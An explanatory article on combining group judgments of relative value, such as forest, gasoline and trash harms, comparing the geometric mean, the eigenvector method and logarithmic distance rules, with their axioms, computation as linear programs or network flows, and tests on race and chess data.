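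With three items, the two methods always agree. With four or more they can differ, and the eigenvector method then shares a defect with the arithmetic mean: its results can depend on which way the question is asked. Bozóki and Csató give an example with four options. The fourth ranks above the first if people say how much better each option is than the others, but below it if they express the same judgments as how much worse.

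Their example of a group of two is more serious. The first person thinks that option 1 is twice as good as option 3, option 2 is twice as good as option 4, and option 3 is twice as good as option 5, with every other pair equal. The second person has the same opinions with options 3 and 5 exchanged. The eigenvector method gives these weights, in percent:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Group (geometric mean of their answers) |
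|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **23.06** | **23.06** | 22.69 |
| 2 | 22.43 | 22.43 | **23.12** |
| 3 | 20.26 | 17.23 | 18.38 |
| 4 | 17.02 | 17.02 | 17.42 |
| 5 | 17.23 | 20.26 | 18.38 |

Under the eigenvector method, option 1 comes first for each person, but option 2 comes first for the group. Each person thinks option 1 is twice as good as one rival, but they disagree about which rival. Combining their answers makes option 1 √2 times as good as each of two rivals, while option 2 is still twice as good as one. The row geometric mean ties options 1 and 2 for both people and for the group, because it uses products and these are equal (√2 × √2 = 2 × 1). The eigenvector method works with sums, and option 2 has the larger sum in the combined answers (2 + 1 = 3, against √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83).

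The margins here are small, and Bozóki and Csató say that nobody has yet studied how often such reversals occur. Saaty's method remains the most popular in practice, but the row geometric mean avoids the problem without extra calculation. Csató also proved that the row geometric mean gives the only ranking that treats options alike, responds to changes in the answers and preserves any ranking of two options on which everyone agrees. However, *The Fundamental Theorem of Barzilai does not hold* (2019) refutes a well-known attempt to derive the row geometric mean from only two axioms.

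No method of combining answers shows whether they were any good. Brunelli and Fedrizzi describe a person who thinks that B is 9 times as good as A, C is 9 times as good as B, and A is 9 times as good as C. A second person holds the opposite views. The geometric mean of their answers makes all three equal, which is perfectly consistent even though each person's answers are not. Consistency should therefore be checked separately for each person.

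Saaty's check divides the inconsistency in a table by the average for tables filled in at random, and a table passes if the ratio is below 0.1. The first person in that example scores about 6.8. But the test allows smaller contradictions. The median rates from the forest example score about 0.009, even though they could reverse the choice between the road and the depot. With three items, the product of two rates could be 2.6 times the third and the table would still pass.

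### Extreme, zero and infinite answers

One extreme answer can raise or lower the geometric mean by any factor. In a group of three, multiplying one person's answer by a million multiplies the result by 100. In an example from Forman and Peniwati's *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1996), two people think option 2 is twice as good as option 1, while a third thinks option 1 is 99 times as good as option 2. The geometric mean puts option 1 ahead by a factor of 2.91. Any answer above 4 from the third person would have overruled the other two.

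One extreme answer affects the geometric mean less as the group grows. Among 100 people, multiplying one answer by a million raises the result by only 15%. The arithmetic mean is far more sensitive. If the highest of the earlier answers of 1, 2 and 32 bags becomes 32 million, the geometric mean rises a hundredfold, to 400, but the arithmetic mean rises to more than 10 million. No consistent pair-by-pair rule can fully avoid sensitivity to extreme answers, because the theorem implies that anyone with a positive exponent can move the result without limit.

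An answer of 0 is worse, because it makes the product of all the answers 0, and so the group's rate is 0 however many other people voted. Someone who thinks that trash does no harm would give this answer for the rate from a bag of trash to a gallon of gasoline. If someone else thinks that gasoline does no harm, their rate is infinite and the product is undefined. A group can avoid this by accepting only positive, finite answers, but that excludes people who sincerely believe that no amount of trash is as bad as losing a forest. It can instead replace 0 with a small number, but the result depends on which number it chooses. In a group of three, using 0.000001 instead of 0.001 makes the group's rate ten times smaller.

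Ignoring a person's answers only on the affected pairs breaks consistency. Suppose voter 3 in the forest example gives a rate between acres and gallons but none involving trash. The geometric means of the remaining answers are 181.7 gallons for an acre, 1.41 bags for a gallon and 245 bags for an acre, but multiplying the first two gives 257 bags for an acre.

### Limiting the influence of extreme answers

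A common remedy is to drop the highest and lowest answers for each pair. With three voters, this leaves only the median, so the original contradiction returns. In larger groups, it removes different people from different pairs, so the product condition can still fail. Removing the same people from every pair keeps the rates consistent but discards their moderate answers along with their extreme ones. Removing voter 3, for example, lowers the value of an acre from 330 bags to 245.

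Capping the answers causes a similar problem. If no one may value an acre at more than 500 bags, voter 3's answer of 600 becomes 500 and the group's rate falls to 311, while the other two rates still multiply to 330. The group could stay consistent by capping voter 3's weight for an acre instead, but that would also lower voter 3's other rate for an acre, which wasn't extreme, from 200 to 167 gallons. A cap set in gallons rather than bags would also have restricted different people.

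Saaty's scale from 1 to 9 caps every answer in advance, so one person in a group of three can change the result by a factor of at most 4.3, by moving from one end of the scale to the other. But some consistent opinions don't fit on the scale. Someone who thinks that A is 5 times as important as B and B is 3 times as important as C should say that A is 15 times as important as C, but the highest answer available is 9. None of the forest voters could say that an acre is as bad as 100 gallons or more.

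Saaty directly compares only things that differ by a factor of 9 or less, and links the rest through intermediate items. For example, he links a cherry tomato to a large watermelon through a lime and a honeydew melon, and concludes that the watermelon is about 488 times as big. This works for fruit, where intermediate sizes are easy to find. For forests and trash, someone would have to choose the intermediate harms, and errors would multiply along the chain.

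The remaining option is to stop settling each pair separately. Csató mentions a method by Noel Bryson (1995) that still finds the correct weights when a single answer is an outlier. Minimising absolute instead of squared differences in logarithms also reduces the influence of extreme answers, but the group's rate between forest and gasoline can then depend on what people think about trash.

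## Which consistent rule stays closest to the median?

A group that wants consistent rates has to choose between staying close to the median and settling each pair separately. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that any group judging linked quantities faces a similar choice. They consider rules that accept any consistent answers, return consistent results, treat people equally, and favour neither side when a group splits between two sets of answers. No such rule can both settle each item separately and keep the same result when one person replaces their own answers with the group's.

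The geometric mean fails the last requirement. If three people put a gallon of gasoline at 1, 2 and 32 bags of trash, the geometric mean is 4. If the person who said 32 changes their answer to the group's 4, the result falls to 2, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. Rules that look for the consistent rates nearest to everyone's answers meet this requirement but, unlike the geometric mean, do not set the rate for each pair separately.

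### Distance-based rules

The median of a set of numbers is also the value with the smallest total distance from them. For answers of 1, 2 and 32, the total distance from 2 is 1 + 0 + 30 = 31, while from 1 or from 3 it is 32. In their 2016 paper, Conitzer and colleagues used this property to extend the median to several quantities. Their distance-based rules choose the consistent rates t that minimise

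Σ |g(t_ab) − g(t_ab,i)|,

where the sum covers every person i and every pair of quantities a and b, t_ab,i is person i's answer for that pair, and g is a function that sets the scale for measuring distance. The function must be strictly monotone, which means that it always rises or always falls.

With two quantities, every such rule gives the median, because a monotone function leaves the same answer in the middle. With more quantities, every such rule still gives the medians if they are consistent, since no other rates are closer on any pair. Dietrich and List show that the medians are consistent if, for any two people, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every item. The same person then gives the median answer on every item, and that person's answers are consistent. When the medians conflict, at least one has to change, and the choice of g affects which ones do.

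The simplest choice is g(x) = x, which measures plain linear distance. The table compares three ways of repairing the forest medians of 200, 2 and 300:

| Acre of forest, in gallons | Gallon of gasoline, in bags | Acre of forest, in bags | Total linear distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 300 | 602.5 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 652 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 702 |

The linear rule gives 200, 1.5 and 300, and no other consistent rates have a smaller total. It changes the rate between gasoline and trash because that rate is a small number. Lowering it from 2 to 1.5 adds only 0.5 to the total, while lowering 200 to 150 adds 50 and raising 300 to 400 adds 100. All three changes are by the same factor, 4/3.

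### Units and the direction of the question

The numbers for forest are large only because an acre is a large area. If people measure forest in square metres, their answers about forest become 4,047 times smaller, and the linear rule counts any change to them as small. The rule then keeps the gallon at 2 bags and lowers the acre to 150 gallons. With a $1 tax on a bag of trash, the tax on a gallon of gasoline rises from $1.50 to $2.00, although nobody has changed their mind and only the unit for forest is different. In this example, the tax switches to $2.00 when the unit of area falls below a hundredth of an acre, so hectares give $1.50 and square feet give $2.00.

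Reversing the questions has a similar effect. Suppose people say how many acres are as bad as a gallon and how many are as bad as a bag. Their answers about forest are now small fractions, such as 1/200, and the linear rule gives 200 gallons for an acre, 2 bags for a gallon and 400 bags for an acre. Three ways of recording the same opinions produce three different results, the same three that the group could get by skipping one of its questions.

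Conitzer and colleagues base two requirements on these failures. Independence of units requires that converting everyone's answers to a new unit converts the group's rates in the same way and changes nothing else. Independence of direction requires that replacing each person's answer for a pair with its reciprocal also replaces the group's rate with its reciprocal.

The logarithmic distance rule, with g(x) = log x, meets both. If a change of unit multiplies every rate for a pair by k, log k cancels from the difference between log(k × t) and log(k × t_i). Taking reciprocals only changes the sign of the difference, which the absolute value removes. The distance between two rates depends only on their ratio, so moving from 2 to 1.5 covers the same distance as moving from 200 to 150. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies every distance by the same constant.

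### Two theorems that lead to the logarithm

The first theorem explains why a group might want a distance-based rule at all. It considers rules that give each possible set of group rates a penalty, depending on people's answers, and select the consistent set with the lowest penalty. The penalty is zero when everyone's answers match the group's rates exactly. The theorem has three premises:

- Separability across people: the total penalty is the sum of a penalty for each person, with the same formula for everyone.
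- Separability across pairs: the total is also the sum of a penalty for each pair, with the same formula for every pair.
- The median: when there are only two quantities, the rule selects the median and nothing else.

Conitzer and colleagues prove that every rule satisfying these premises is a distance-based rule with a strictly monotone g. The two kinds of separability reduce the problem to a single function h(x, y), the penalty when one person answers x for one pair and the group's rate is y. The median premise then fixes the shape of h in two steps.

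First, the penalty must be symmetric. Suppose h(x, y) were smaller than h(y, x), and n + 1 people answer x while n answer y, so the median is x. The total penalty is n × h(y, x) for choosing x and (n + 1) × h(x, y) for choosing y. For a large enough n, the second total is smaller, so the rule would not choose the median.

The penalties must also add up along a line, so that h(x, y) + h(y, z) = h(x, z) whenever y lies between x and z. Suppose the sum is greater than h(x, z), and let n people answer x, n answer z and one answer y. The median is y, but for large n the total penalty would be smaller at z. Now suppose the sum is less than h(x, z), and let n + 1 people answer x and n answer z. The median is x, but for large n the total penalty would be smaller at y. Penalties therefore behave like distances along a line. If g(x) is the penalty between 1 and x, with a minus sign for values below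 1, then h(x, y) = |g(x) − g(y)|.

Squared penalties don't add up in this way. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 4 is twice as long as the step from 1 to 2, so its square is four times as large, not twice. Logarithmic least squares, which leads to the geometric mean, satisfies both kinds of separability and both kinds of independence. It fails only the median premise, so the choice between the two rules depends on how a group wants to combine answers when there are just two quantities.

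The second theorem selects the logarithm from among the distance-based rules, using a stronger requirement about units. Strong independence of units says that a change of units must leave every individual distance unchanged: |g(kx) − g(ky)| = |g(x) − g(y)| for all positive k, x and y. It follows that g(kx) − g(x) is the same for every x. We can set g(1) = 0, since adding a constant to g changes no distance, and then

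g(kx) = g(k) + g(x).

The only strictly monotone solutions are multiples of the logarithm, and they all give the same rule. This rule also treats both directions of a question alike. Requiring that property instead of independence from units would not have been enough, because g(x) = x − 1/x has it too, but gives distances that depend on the units.

Strong independence is a stronger condition than the argument about acres and square metres supports. That argument concerns the group's rates, while strong independence concerns the penalties used to find them. In principle, a change of units could alter the penalties without ever altering the rates they select. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this is true of some other distance-based rule, but they rule it out when g has a slope everywhere and, on any closed interval of positive numbers, the slope stays between two positive limits.

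The proof builds a group of 2n + 1 people for whom two outcomes tie. The outcomes differ on two pairs, and switching from one outcome to the other lowers the penalty on one pair by as much as it raises the penalty on the other. Changing the units of a quantity that belongs to only one of those pairs can change only one of these amounts, so unless the strong condition holds, the tie breaks and the result changes. A rival to the logarithm would therefore need an unusual g, perhaps one with kinks or flat spots, so the gap matters more for the mathematics than for choosing a rule.

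Cook and Kress took a similar approach to tables of pairwise comparisons earlier, in *Deriving weights from pairwise comparison ratio matrices* (1988). They set out axioms for the distance between two such tables, proved that only one measure satisfies them, and took the weights from the nearest consistent table.

### The forest votes produce a tie

Minimising total logarithmic distance means minimising the product of all the factors by which the group's rates differ from people's answers. If the group puts an acre at 200 gallons, it differs from the answers of 100, 300 and 200 by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1, which multiply to 3. The other two medians also give products of 3, so the inconsistent medians have a total of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The first two medians imply 400 bags for an acre and the third is 300, so consistent rates have to absorb a further factor of 4/3:

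| Acre, in gallons | Gallon, in bags | Acre, in bags | Product for each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 3, 3, 4 | 36 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 300 | 3, 4, 3 | 36 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 4, 3, 3 | 36 |
| 181.7 | 1.817 | 330.2 | 3.30, 3.30, 3.30 | 36 |

All four outcomes tie, and so does every other way of dividing the factor of 4/3 among the three pairs. The tied outcomes are exactly the consistent rates at which an acre is worth at most 200 gallons, a gallon at most 2 bags, and an acre at least 300 bags. The last row is the outcome of the geometric mean, which happens to divide the factor equally with these votes.

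Because of the tie, an acre may be as bad as anything from 300 to 400 bags, so the public body cannot use the rule to decide whether clearing an acre for a road is worse than creating 350 bags of trash at a depot. The tax on a gallon may likewise be anything from $1.50 to $2.00. Zhang and colleagues observe that only one rule satisfies the axioms, which is unusual in voting theory, but here that rule allows a wide range of outcomes.

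Ties like this occur whenever three people with consistent rates have conflicting medians. For any two pairs, at least two of the three people are at or above the median on each, so at least one person is at or above both. That person's third rate is at least the product of the two medians. By the same reasoning, someone's third rate is at most that product. Replacing the third median with the product therefore keeps it within the range of people's answers. Within that range, moving a median away from the middle answer takes it further from two people and nearer to one. The total distance from people's answers rises by the same amount whichever median is changed, so the rule doesn't favor any of the three repairs.

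In larger groups, a tie of the same width remains if people fall into three equal camps with these opinions. The tie narrows if many people give different answers close to the medians, because the penalty for moving further from a median grows faster after each person's answer is passed. The consistent set that is closest to the medians overall can match none of them, as in an example that Conitzer and colleagues mention.

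Their definition allows a rule to return several sets of rates, so a group that needs one set must also have a way to break ties. It could draw lots or pick a favoured pair, but the first leaves the result to chance and the second is arbitrary. A more principled method is to choose the tied outcome with the smallest sum of squared logarithmic differences. This always leaves exactly one outcome if the comparisons link all the quantities, and it respects independence of units and direction. For the forest votes, it gives the geometric-mean outcome.

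Breaking ties by squared differences lets extreme answers affect the result, but only within the tied range. Suppose voter 3 puts a gallon at 30 bags instead of 3, and so an acre at 6,000 bags instead of 600. The medians and the range of ties stay the same. The tie-break moves the result from 182, 1.82 and 330 to 200, 2 and 400, which is the edge of the range. The geometric mean has no such limit and would move to 182, 3.91 and 711. Dividing the factor of 4/3 equally among the pairs would avoid even the smaller movement, but with more than three quantities there are several overlapping contradictions and no single factor to divide.

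### Adding a third quantity

With a pair-by-pair rule, a new quantity cannot disturb the rates that the group already has. With a distance-based rule it can. Here, in full, are the votes behind Zhang and colleagues' example of conflicting medians:

| Voter | Gasoline, in units of trash | Trash, in units of deforestation | Gasoline, in units of deforestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
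| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the group compares only gasoline and trash, the logarithmic distance rule makes gasoline twice as bad as trash. When deforestation is added, the solution that Zhang and colleagues publish is 0.5, 4 and 2, which makes gasoline half as bad as trash, even though nobody has changed their view of either. But this is another tie, because any rate from 0.5 to 2 between gasoline and trash can be part of a best outcome. A suitable tie-break could have kept the original 2.

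A slightly larger group doesn't have that option. Suppose two people share voter 1's opinions, three share voter 2's and two share voter 3's. The medians are the same as before, and four of the seven people still say that gasoline is twice as bad as trash. Lowering that rate moves it away from four people and towards three, so the total distance grows by the size of the move. Changing either of the other medians moves it away from five people and towards two, so the total distance grows by three times the size of the move. The only best outcome is now 0.5, 4 and 2. The rate with the narrowest majority is the one that changes, so the group ranks trash as worse than gasoline although most of its members disagree.

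This can be reasonable if the answers are estimates of a fact. *Aggregating Quantitative Relative Judgments* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of rule to race results. In one example, Alice has run only in New York, in 4:10, and Charlie only in Chicago, in 4:09. Bob ran both races, finishing eight minutes behind Alice in New York and eight minutes ahead of Charlie in Chicago. Bob's results suggest that Alice is faster than Charlie, even though Charlie has the better time. Answers about deforestation can similarly be indirect evidence about gasoline and trash. The case is weaker when the answers express values, because the four people who think gasoline is worse than trash have already given their view on that question.

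### Should every pair count equally?

The reversal depends on separability across pairs, which gives every pair the same weight, so the list of quantities affects how much each opinion counts. Suppose the group splits forest into pine and oak, and everyone judges an acre of either to be as bad as they judged an acre of forest. The forest medians of 200 gallons and 300 bags now appear twice, once for each kind, but the median of 2 bags for a gallon appears once. Changing that one takes the smallest total adjustment, so the tie disappears and the rates become 200, 1.5 and 300. If the group instead splits gasoline into regular and premium, changing the rate between acres and bags takes the smallest adjustment, and the rates become 200, 2 and 400. The road does less harm than the depot after the forest split and more after the gasoline split.

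Counting every pair also counts the same opinion several times. If someone compares ten quantities and has an unusual view only about forest, that view affects all nine comparisons that involve forest.

A group could give some pairs more weight than others. Zhang and colleagues attach a weight to each vote, and Xu and colleagues do so in a more general model that also allows squared and other penalties. The rule remains independent of units, because changing units still doesn't affect any distance. But someone has to choose the weights, and small differences between them can change the result a lot. In the forest example, if the pair of gasoline and trash gets 1% less weight than the other two, only that pair's rate changes, and a gallon is as bad as 1.5 bags. If the pair of forest and trash gets 1% less weight instead, the gallon stays at 2 bags and an acre rises to 400 bags.

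### Are the answers errors around a true rate?

Conitzer and colleagues also give a statistical argument for distance-based rules. Suppose that a true set of rates exists and that people's answers are noisy readings of it. Suppose also that, when the true rate for a pair is t, the probability of an answer t_i is proportional to

e^(−|g(t) − g(t_i)|).

If the errors are independent across people and pairs, the probability of all the answers together is the product of these terms, and its logarithm is a constant minus the total distance. The rates with the smallest total distance are then the ones that make the observed answers most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate.

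Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, proves that a rule based on adding up scores is a maximum-likelihood estimate only if it meets a balance condition. Here, that means the terms for all possible answers must add up to the same total whatever the true rate is. The logarithmic rule meets this condition if we measure answers on a logarithmic scale. Linear distance with the same error formula does not meet it, because answers cannot fall below zero, which leaves less room for underestimates when the true rate is small.

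Under the logarithmic version, an answer wrong by a factor of 10 is a tenth as likely as the right answer, and half of all answers fall within a factor of 2 of the truth. If the logarithms of people's errors instead follow a normal distribution, logarithmic least squares, and therefore the geometric mean, gives the best estimate. *R&D evaluation methodology based on group-AHP with uncertainty* (2021) uses that method and cites a 1991 finding by Shrestha and Rahman that this distribution best describes inconsistency in people's comparisons.

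The two distributions differ most in the likelihood they give to answers that are far off. Under the first, an answer that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 is one thousandth as likely as the right one. Under a normal distribution with the same spread, it is about seven millionths as likely. That is so improbable that the estimate has to move towards the answer, whereas under the first distribution the answer can be left as a mistake. Data on how people's answers scatter could help to decide between the two, at least for questions with a known answer.

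It is hard to accept that errors are independent across pairs when a person's answers are consistent. If they overstate an acre's value in gallons and a gallon's value in bags, they must also overstate an acre's value in bags. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their model generally produces inconsistent answers, and suggest either treating consistent ones as a remarkable accident or excluding the inconsistent ones and rescaling the probabilities. It seems more natural to suppose that people misjudge the quantities themselves, so that someone who overrates forest does so in every comparison. Conitzer and colleagues generate votes this way in one of their simulations, with a normally distributed error for each quantity. The maximum-likelihood estimate for such votes is the geometric mean.

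Another difficulty is that the statistical argument works best in small groups, where chance alone can make medians conflict. Dietrich and List show that if people's errors are independent, and each person is more likely than not to avoid overestimating and more likely than not to avoid underestimating, then the medians of a large enough group are almost certain to be right, and therefore consistent. With 1,000 people and the logarithmic error formula, the three forest medians would typically contradict each other by around 5%. A contradiction of one third in a group that size would be strong evidence that people aren't simply making independent errors about the same set of rates.

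Dietrich and List themselves call the independence assumption very unrealistic, because people talk to each other and rely on the same evidence. If a thousand people have read the same misleading article about landfill, adding another thousand of its readers won't correct the error.

A more basic problem is that there may be no true rate. Conitzer and colleagues put "correct" in quotation marks. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) had described votes as noisy perceptions of a correct outcome, but called this only "one potential view" of voting. Pivato notes that this view may be more plausible for problems other than combining preferences. The view suits measured rates much better than judged ones.

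*Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* compares this view with another, in which voting is a search for the nearest consensus. In that second view, the logarithmic distance rule finds the consistent rates that everyone could adopt with the least total change to their answers, and there doesn't have to be a true rate. But measuring change by logarithms still needs a justification, because it counts doubling the value of a gallon as the same concession as doubling the value of an acre, even if the person making the concession cares far more about forests.

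It also makes the median premise harder to defend. Suppose 51 people say a gallon of gasoline does as much harm as 1 bag of trash, and 49 say it does as much as 100 bags. The median is 1 and the geometric mean is about 9.5. The median is the better answer if the 49 misread the question, but if they sincerely think gasoline is that harmful, the median gives the same rate as if they had agreed with the majority.

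## How is the result computed, and how well do the methods perform?

With three quantities, a group can find the logarithmic distance rule's result by comparing a few medians. Twenty people comparing every pair of twenty quantities need a computer, because they give 3,800 answers with many overlapping contradictions. Taking logarithms removes the effect of units and also makes the computation easier, because it turns multiplication into addition, and standard software can minimise a total of absolute differences between sums. This method doesn't work for the linear distance rule, because its rates still have to be multiplied.

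### The linear program

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of every answer.
2. Give each quantity an unknown score, and fix one of the scores at 0.
3. Find the scores whose differences are closest in total to the logarithms of the answers.
4. Convert each score back into a weight by raising the base of the logarithm to that power.

Conitzer and colleagues write the third step as a linear program, which is a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. If s_a and s_b are the scores of two quantities and t_ab,i is person i's rate from a to b, the program is:

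minimise Σ d_ab,i

subject to d_ab,i ≥ s_a − s_b − log t_ab,i and d_ab,i ≥ log t_ab,i − s_a + s_b.

The two inequalities make each d at least as large as the absolute difference, and minimising the sum stops each d from being any larger. The rates are consistent because they all come from one set of scores. For the forest votes, with the score for a bag of trash fixed at 0, the program has two unknown scores and nine values of d. One solution, in base-10 logarithms, is 2.477 for an acre and 0.301 for a gallon. The weights are therefore 300 for an acre, 2 for a gallon and 1 for a bag, so an acre is as bad as 150 gallons.

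The forest votes produce a tie, so that solution is one of many equally good ones. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, stops at a corner of the set of best solutions. Here the corners are the three repairs that change a single median, so the tax on a gallon would be $1.50 or $2.00 depending on which corner the software reaches. To break the tie in a particular way, a group has to run a further calculation, such as minimising the squared differences while keeping the total at its minimum.

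### Hill climbing

Conitzer and colleagues also describe a shortcut that uses only medians. It starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts one quantity's weight at a time. Each answer about that quantity implies a weight for it if the other weights are right. For example, if an acre currently has weight 245, someone who equates an acre with 100 gallons implies a weight of 2.45 for a gallon. Resetting the weight to the median of these implied weights reduces the total disagreement as far as changing that weight alone can. The procedure stops when changing any single weight would not reduce the disagreement further.

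For the forest votes, with every weight starting at 1 and the bag staying there, three steps are enough:

| Weight reset | Implied votes | New weight | Product of all factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acre | 100, 200, 200, 300, 300, 600 | 245 | 81 |
| Gallon | 0.82, 1, 1.22, 2, 2.45, 3 | 1.57 | 54 |
| Acre | 157, 200, 300, 313, 470, 600 | 306 | 36 |

With six implied votes, any value between the middle two is equally good, and the table uses their geometric mean. The last column shows the total disagreement as a product of factors, and 36 is the minimum.

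Hill climbing can also stop too early, as Zhang and colleagues show with six quantities and one person whose answers are inconsistent. In base-2 logarithms, the person puts quantity 1 one unit above quantity 4, quantity 2 one unit above quantity 5, and quantity 3 one unit above quantity 6, and says that every other pair is equal. Giving all six the same score misses three answers by 1 each, for a loss of 3. If the procedure starts with scores of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the three unequal pairs are right, but six other pairs are wrong by 1, for a loss of 6. The implied votes for quantity 1 are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their median is 1, so its score doesn't change. The other five scores don't change either, so the procedure stops at a loss of 6.

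Lowering the first three scores together would fix this, because it improves six comparisons and worsens only three. Hill climbing misses the improvement because it moves one score at a time. It can also be very slow. If the person puts quantity 1 above quantity 2 by a small amount ε, the scores fall by ε at a time, so the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε.

### Votes as links in a network

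Zhang and colleagues found a faster exact method by treating the answers as a network. Each quantity is a point, and each answer is a link between two points. A link can carry flow in either direction, up to the weight of the answer. Each unit of flow adds the logarithm of the answer to a total if it moves in the direction of the comparison, and subtracts it if it moves the other way. A circulation is a flow in which as much enters each point as leaves it, and the task is to find the circulation with the largest total. With the signs reversed, this is the minimum-cost flow problem, which computer scientists have studied for about seventy years.

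The logarithms of consistent rates add up to zero around any loop, so a circulation can earn something only where answers contradict each other. Let c_i be the logarithm of answer i, w_i its weight and f_i the flow on its link. For any scores, the sum of f_i(s_a − s_b) is zero, because the flow into each point equals the flow out. Therefore

Σ f_i c_i = Σ f_i (c_i − (s_a − s_b)) ≤ Σ w_i |c_i − (s_a − s_b)|.

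The left side is the circulation's total gain, and the right side is the total disagreement between the scores and the answers. The disagreement for any set of scores is at least the gain of any circulation, so if the two are equal, both the scores and the circulation are optimal. Linear programming theory guarantees that such a pair exists.

Here is the match for the votes on gasoline, trash and deforestation that the previous section described. The answers are in base-2 logarithms, and every answer has weight 1:

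| Pair | Three answers | Flow on each | Earned by the flow | Difference between scores | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline to trash | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Trash to deforestation | 2, 2, −2 | 1, 1, −1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Gasoline to deforestation | 3, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 12 | | 12 |

Overall, one unit flows from gasoline to trash, then to deforestation, and back to gasoline. Anyone who doubts the published rates can check this circulation with simple arithmetic, without trusting the software that computed it.

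An optimal circulation can also be used to find the scores. If a link has spare capacity in both directions, the scores must match the answer for that link exactly. If the link is full, the answer only limits the scores on one side. A shortest-path calculation then finds scores that meet all these conditions. In the example, every link is full, and the limits give the whole range of tied results, whereas a linear program gives only one.

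*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* had already stated this relationship for data with one combined rate per pair. Zhang and colleagues built an algorithm on it and proved that the relationship works in both directions. A much faster way to compute the logarithmic distance rule would also give a faster algorithm for minimum-cost flow, or show that minimum-cost flow is no harder than maximum flow, a simpler problem. They said that either result would be a breakthrough.

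### Running times

Ignoring logarithmic factors, their method's running time grows as m^1.5, where m is the number of answers, or as m^(10/7) if all answers have equal weight. At the m^1.5 rate, a thousand times as many answers take about 32,000 times as long.

In *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022) gave an algorithm that solves the flow problem in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of links. Their algorithm makes random choices, which *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2023) eliminated. Xu and colleagues used the 2022 result to show that the logarithmic distance rule can also be computed in almost-linear time.

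They proved the same for a more general problem, in which the penalty for each answer is the absolute difference raised to a power p. With logarithms of rates, p = 1 gives the logarithmic distance rule and p = 2 gives logarithmic least squares. For every p of 1 or more, the result can be computed in almost-linear time with a tiny error. For p below 1, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

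A power below 1 might appeal to a group that worries about extreme answers, because a large error then counts for little more than a small one. But it can penalize a compromise more than siding with one judgment. Suppose p = 1/2, and someone judges an item equal to two others whose scores are 0 and 1. Placing it halfway gives a total penalty of 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while placing it at either end gives only 1. Each such item therefore has to go to one end or the other, and the number of combinations doubles with every item.

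Xu and colleagues use this to encode a known hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They represent each link by two contradictory answers, each putting a different end 1 higher. With p = 1/2, the two answers together add a penalty of 2 if both ends have the same score and 1.41 if the scores are 0 and 1. The scores with the lowest total penalty therefore solve the network problem.

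The almost-linear algorithms have made little practical difference so far. Xu and colleagues, who used standard software for their own experiments, call the ones for general powers "galactic", meaning too complicated to be worth running on data of any realistic size. A group comparing ten or twenty harms does not need such fast algorithms.

Speed matters more when the quantities are combinations of traits. Zhang and colleagues mention kidney patients who differ in age, drinking habits and health. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 types of patient and 523,776 pairs. Using a random sample of the answers can reduce the work. In a dataset of chess results, Xu and colleagues could discard 60% of the comparisons with little loss of accuracy.

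### Tests on artificial votes

Conitzer and colleagues compared hill climbing with the linear program on computer-generated votes. Some votes were random for every pair, some were random but consistent, and some were noisy readings of a true set of scores. Hill climbing always started with every score at 0. Its results were indistinguishable from the linear program's exact ones, and it was much faster. They had built an example by hand in which hill climbing gets stuck, but no such case appeared in the generated votes.

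Zhang and colleagues ran larger tests on a laptop. Their flow method always gave the exact result, while two general-purpose linear programming packages almost never finished on the large cases. Hill climbing was faster than the flow method when the votes were random, but slower when they were noisy readings of true scores. Hill climbing's results were again nearly always as good as the exact ones when everyone compared every pair.

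It did worse when the votes were sparse. In a test with 100 quantities, each voter compared a single pair:

| Number of answers | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing's total disagreement, as a multiple of the minimum | 2.04 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Even 500 answers cover only about a tenth of the 4,950 pairs, so hill climbing does well long before the data are complete. The ratio of 2.04 may exaggerate how bad its scores were. With few answers there are few loops, so consistent scores can match almost every answer. The minimum possible error is then tiny, and even a small error above it produces a large ratio.

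A ratio of 1.02 can mislead in the opposite way, because the total disagreement is within 2% of the minimum but the rates themselves may be much further from the best ones. In the forest example, rates that differ by a third have the same total. Zhang and colleagues add that an approximate result probably loses the properties that justified the rule, and that people may question whether it is legitimate. Since exact methods are fast enough for most purposes, hill climbing is better suited to exploring data than to setting a tax.

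### Predicting races

Artificial votes can be used to test whether a method finds the minimum, but not whether the minimum is useful. Xu and colleagues looked for evidence of that in sport, where scores can be checked against later results. They treated each contest as a set of judgments, for example that one runner is 90 seconds faster than another, and used all earlier contests to predict the next. They didn't need logarithms because these judgments are differences rather than ratios.

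Their main data came from 80 contests at the Tata Steel chess tournament, 878 Formula 1 races, 44 Boston and New York marathons, and 327 online programming contests. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two contestants would do better:

| Method | Chess | Formula 1 | Marathon | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences (p = 1) | 68.4% | 66.5% | 79.6% | 65.3% |
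| Squared differences (p = 2) | 66.8% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 65.6% |
| Contestant's median past score | 64.1% | 54.1% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
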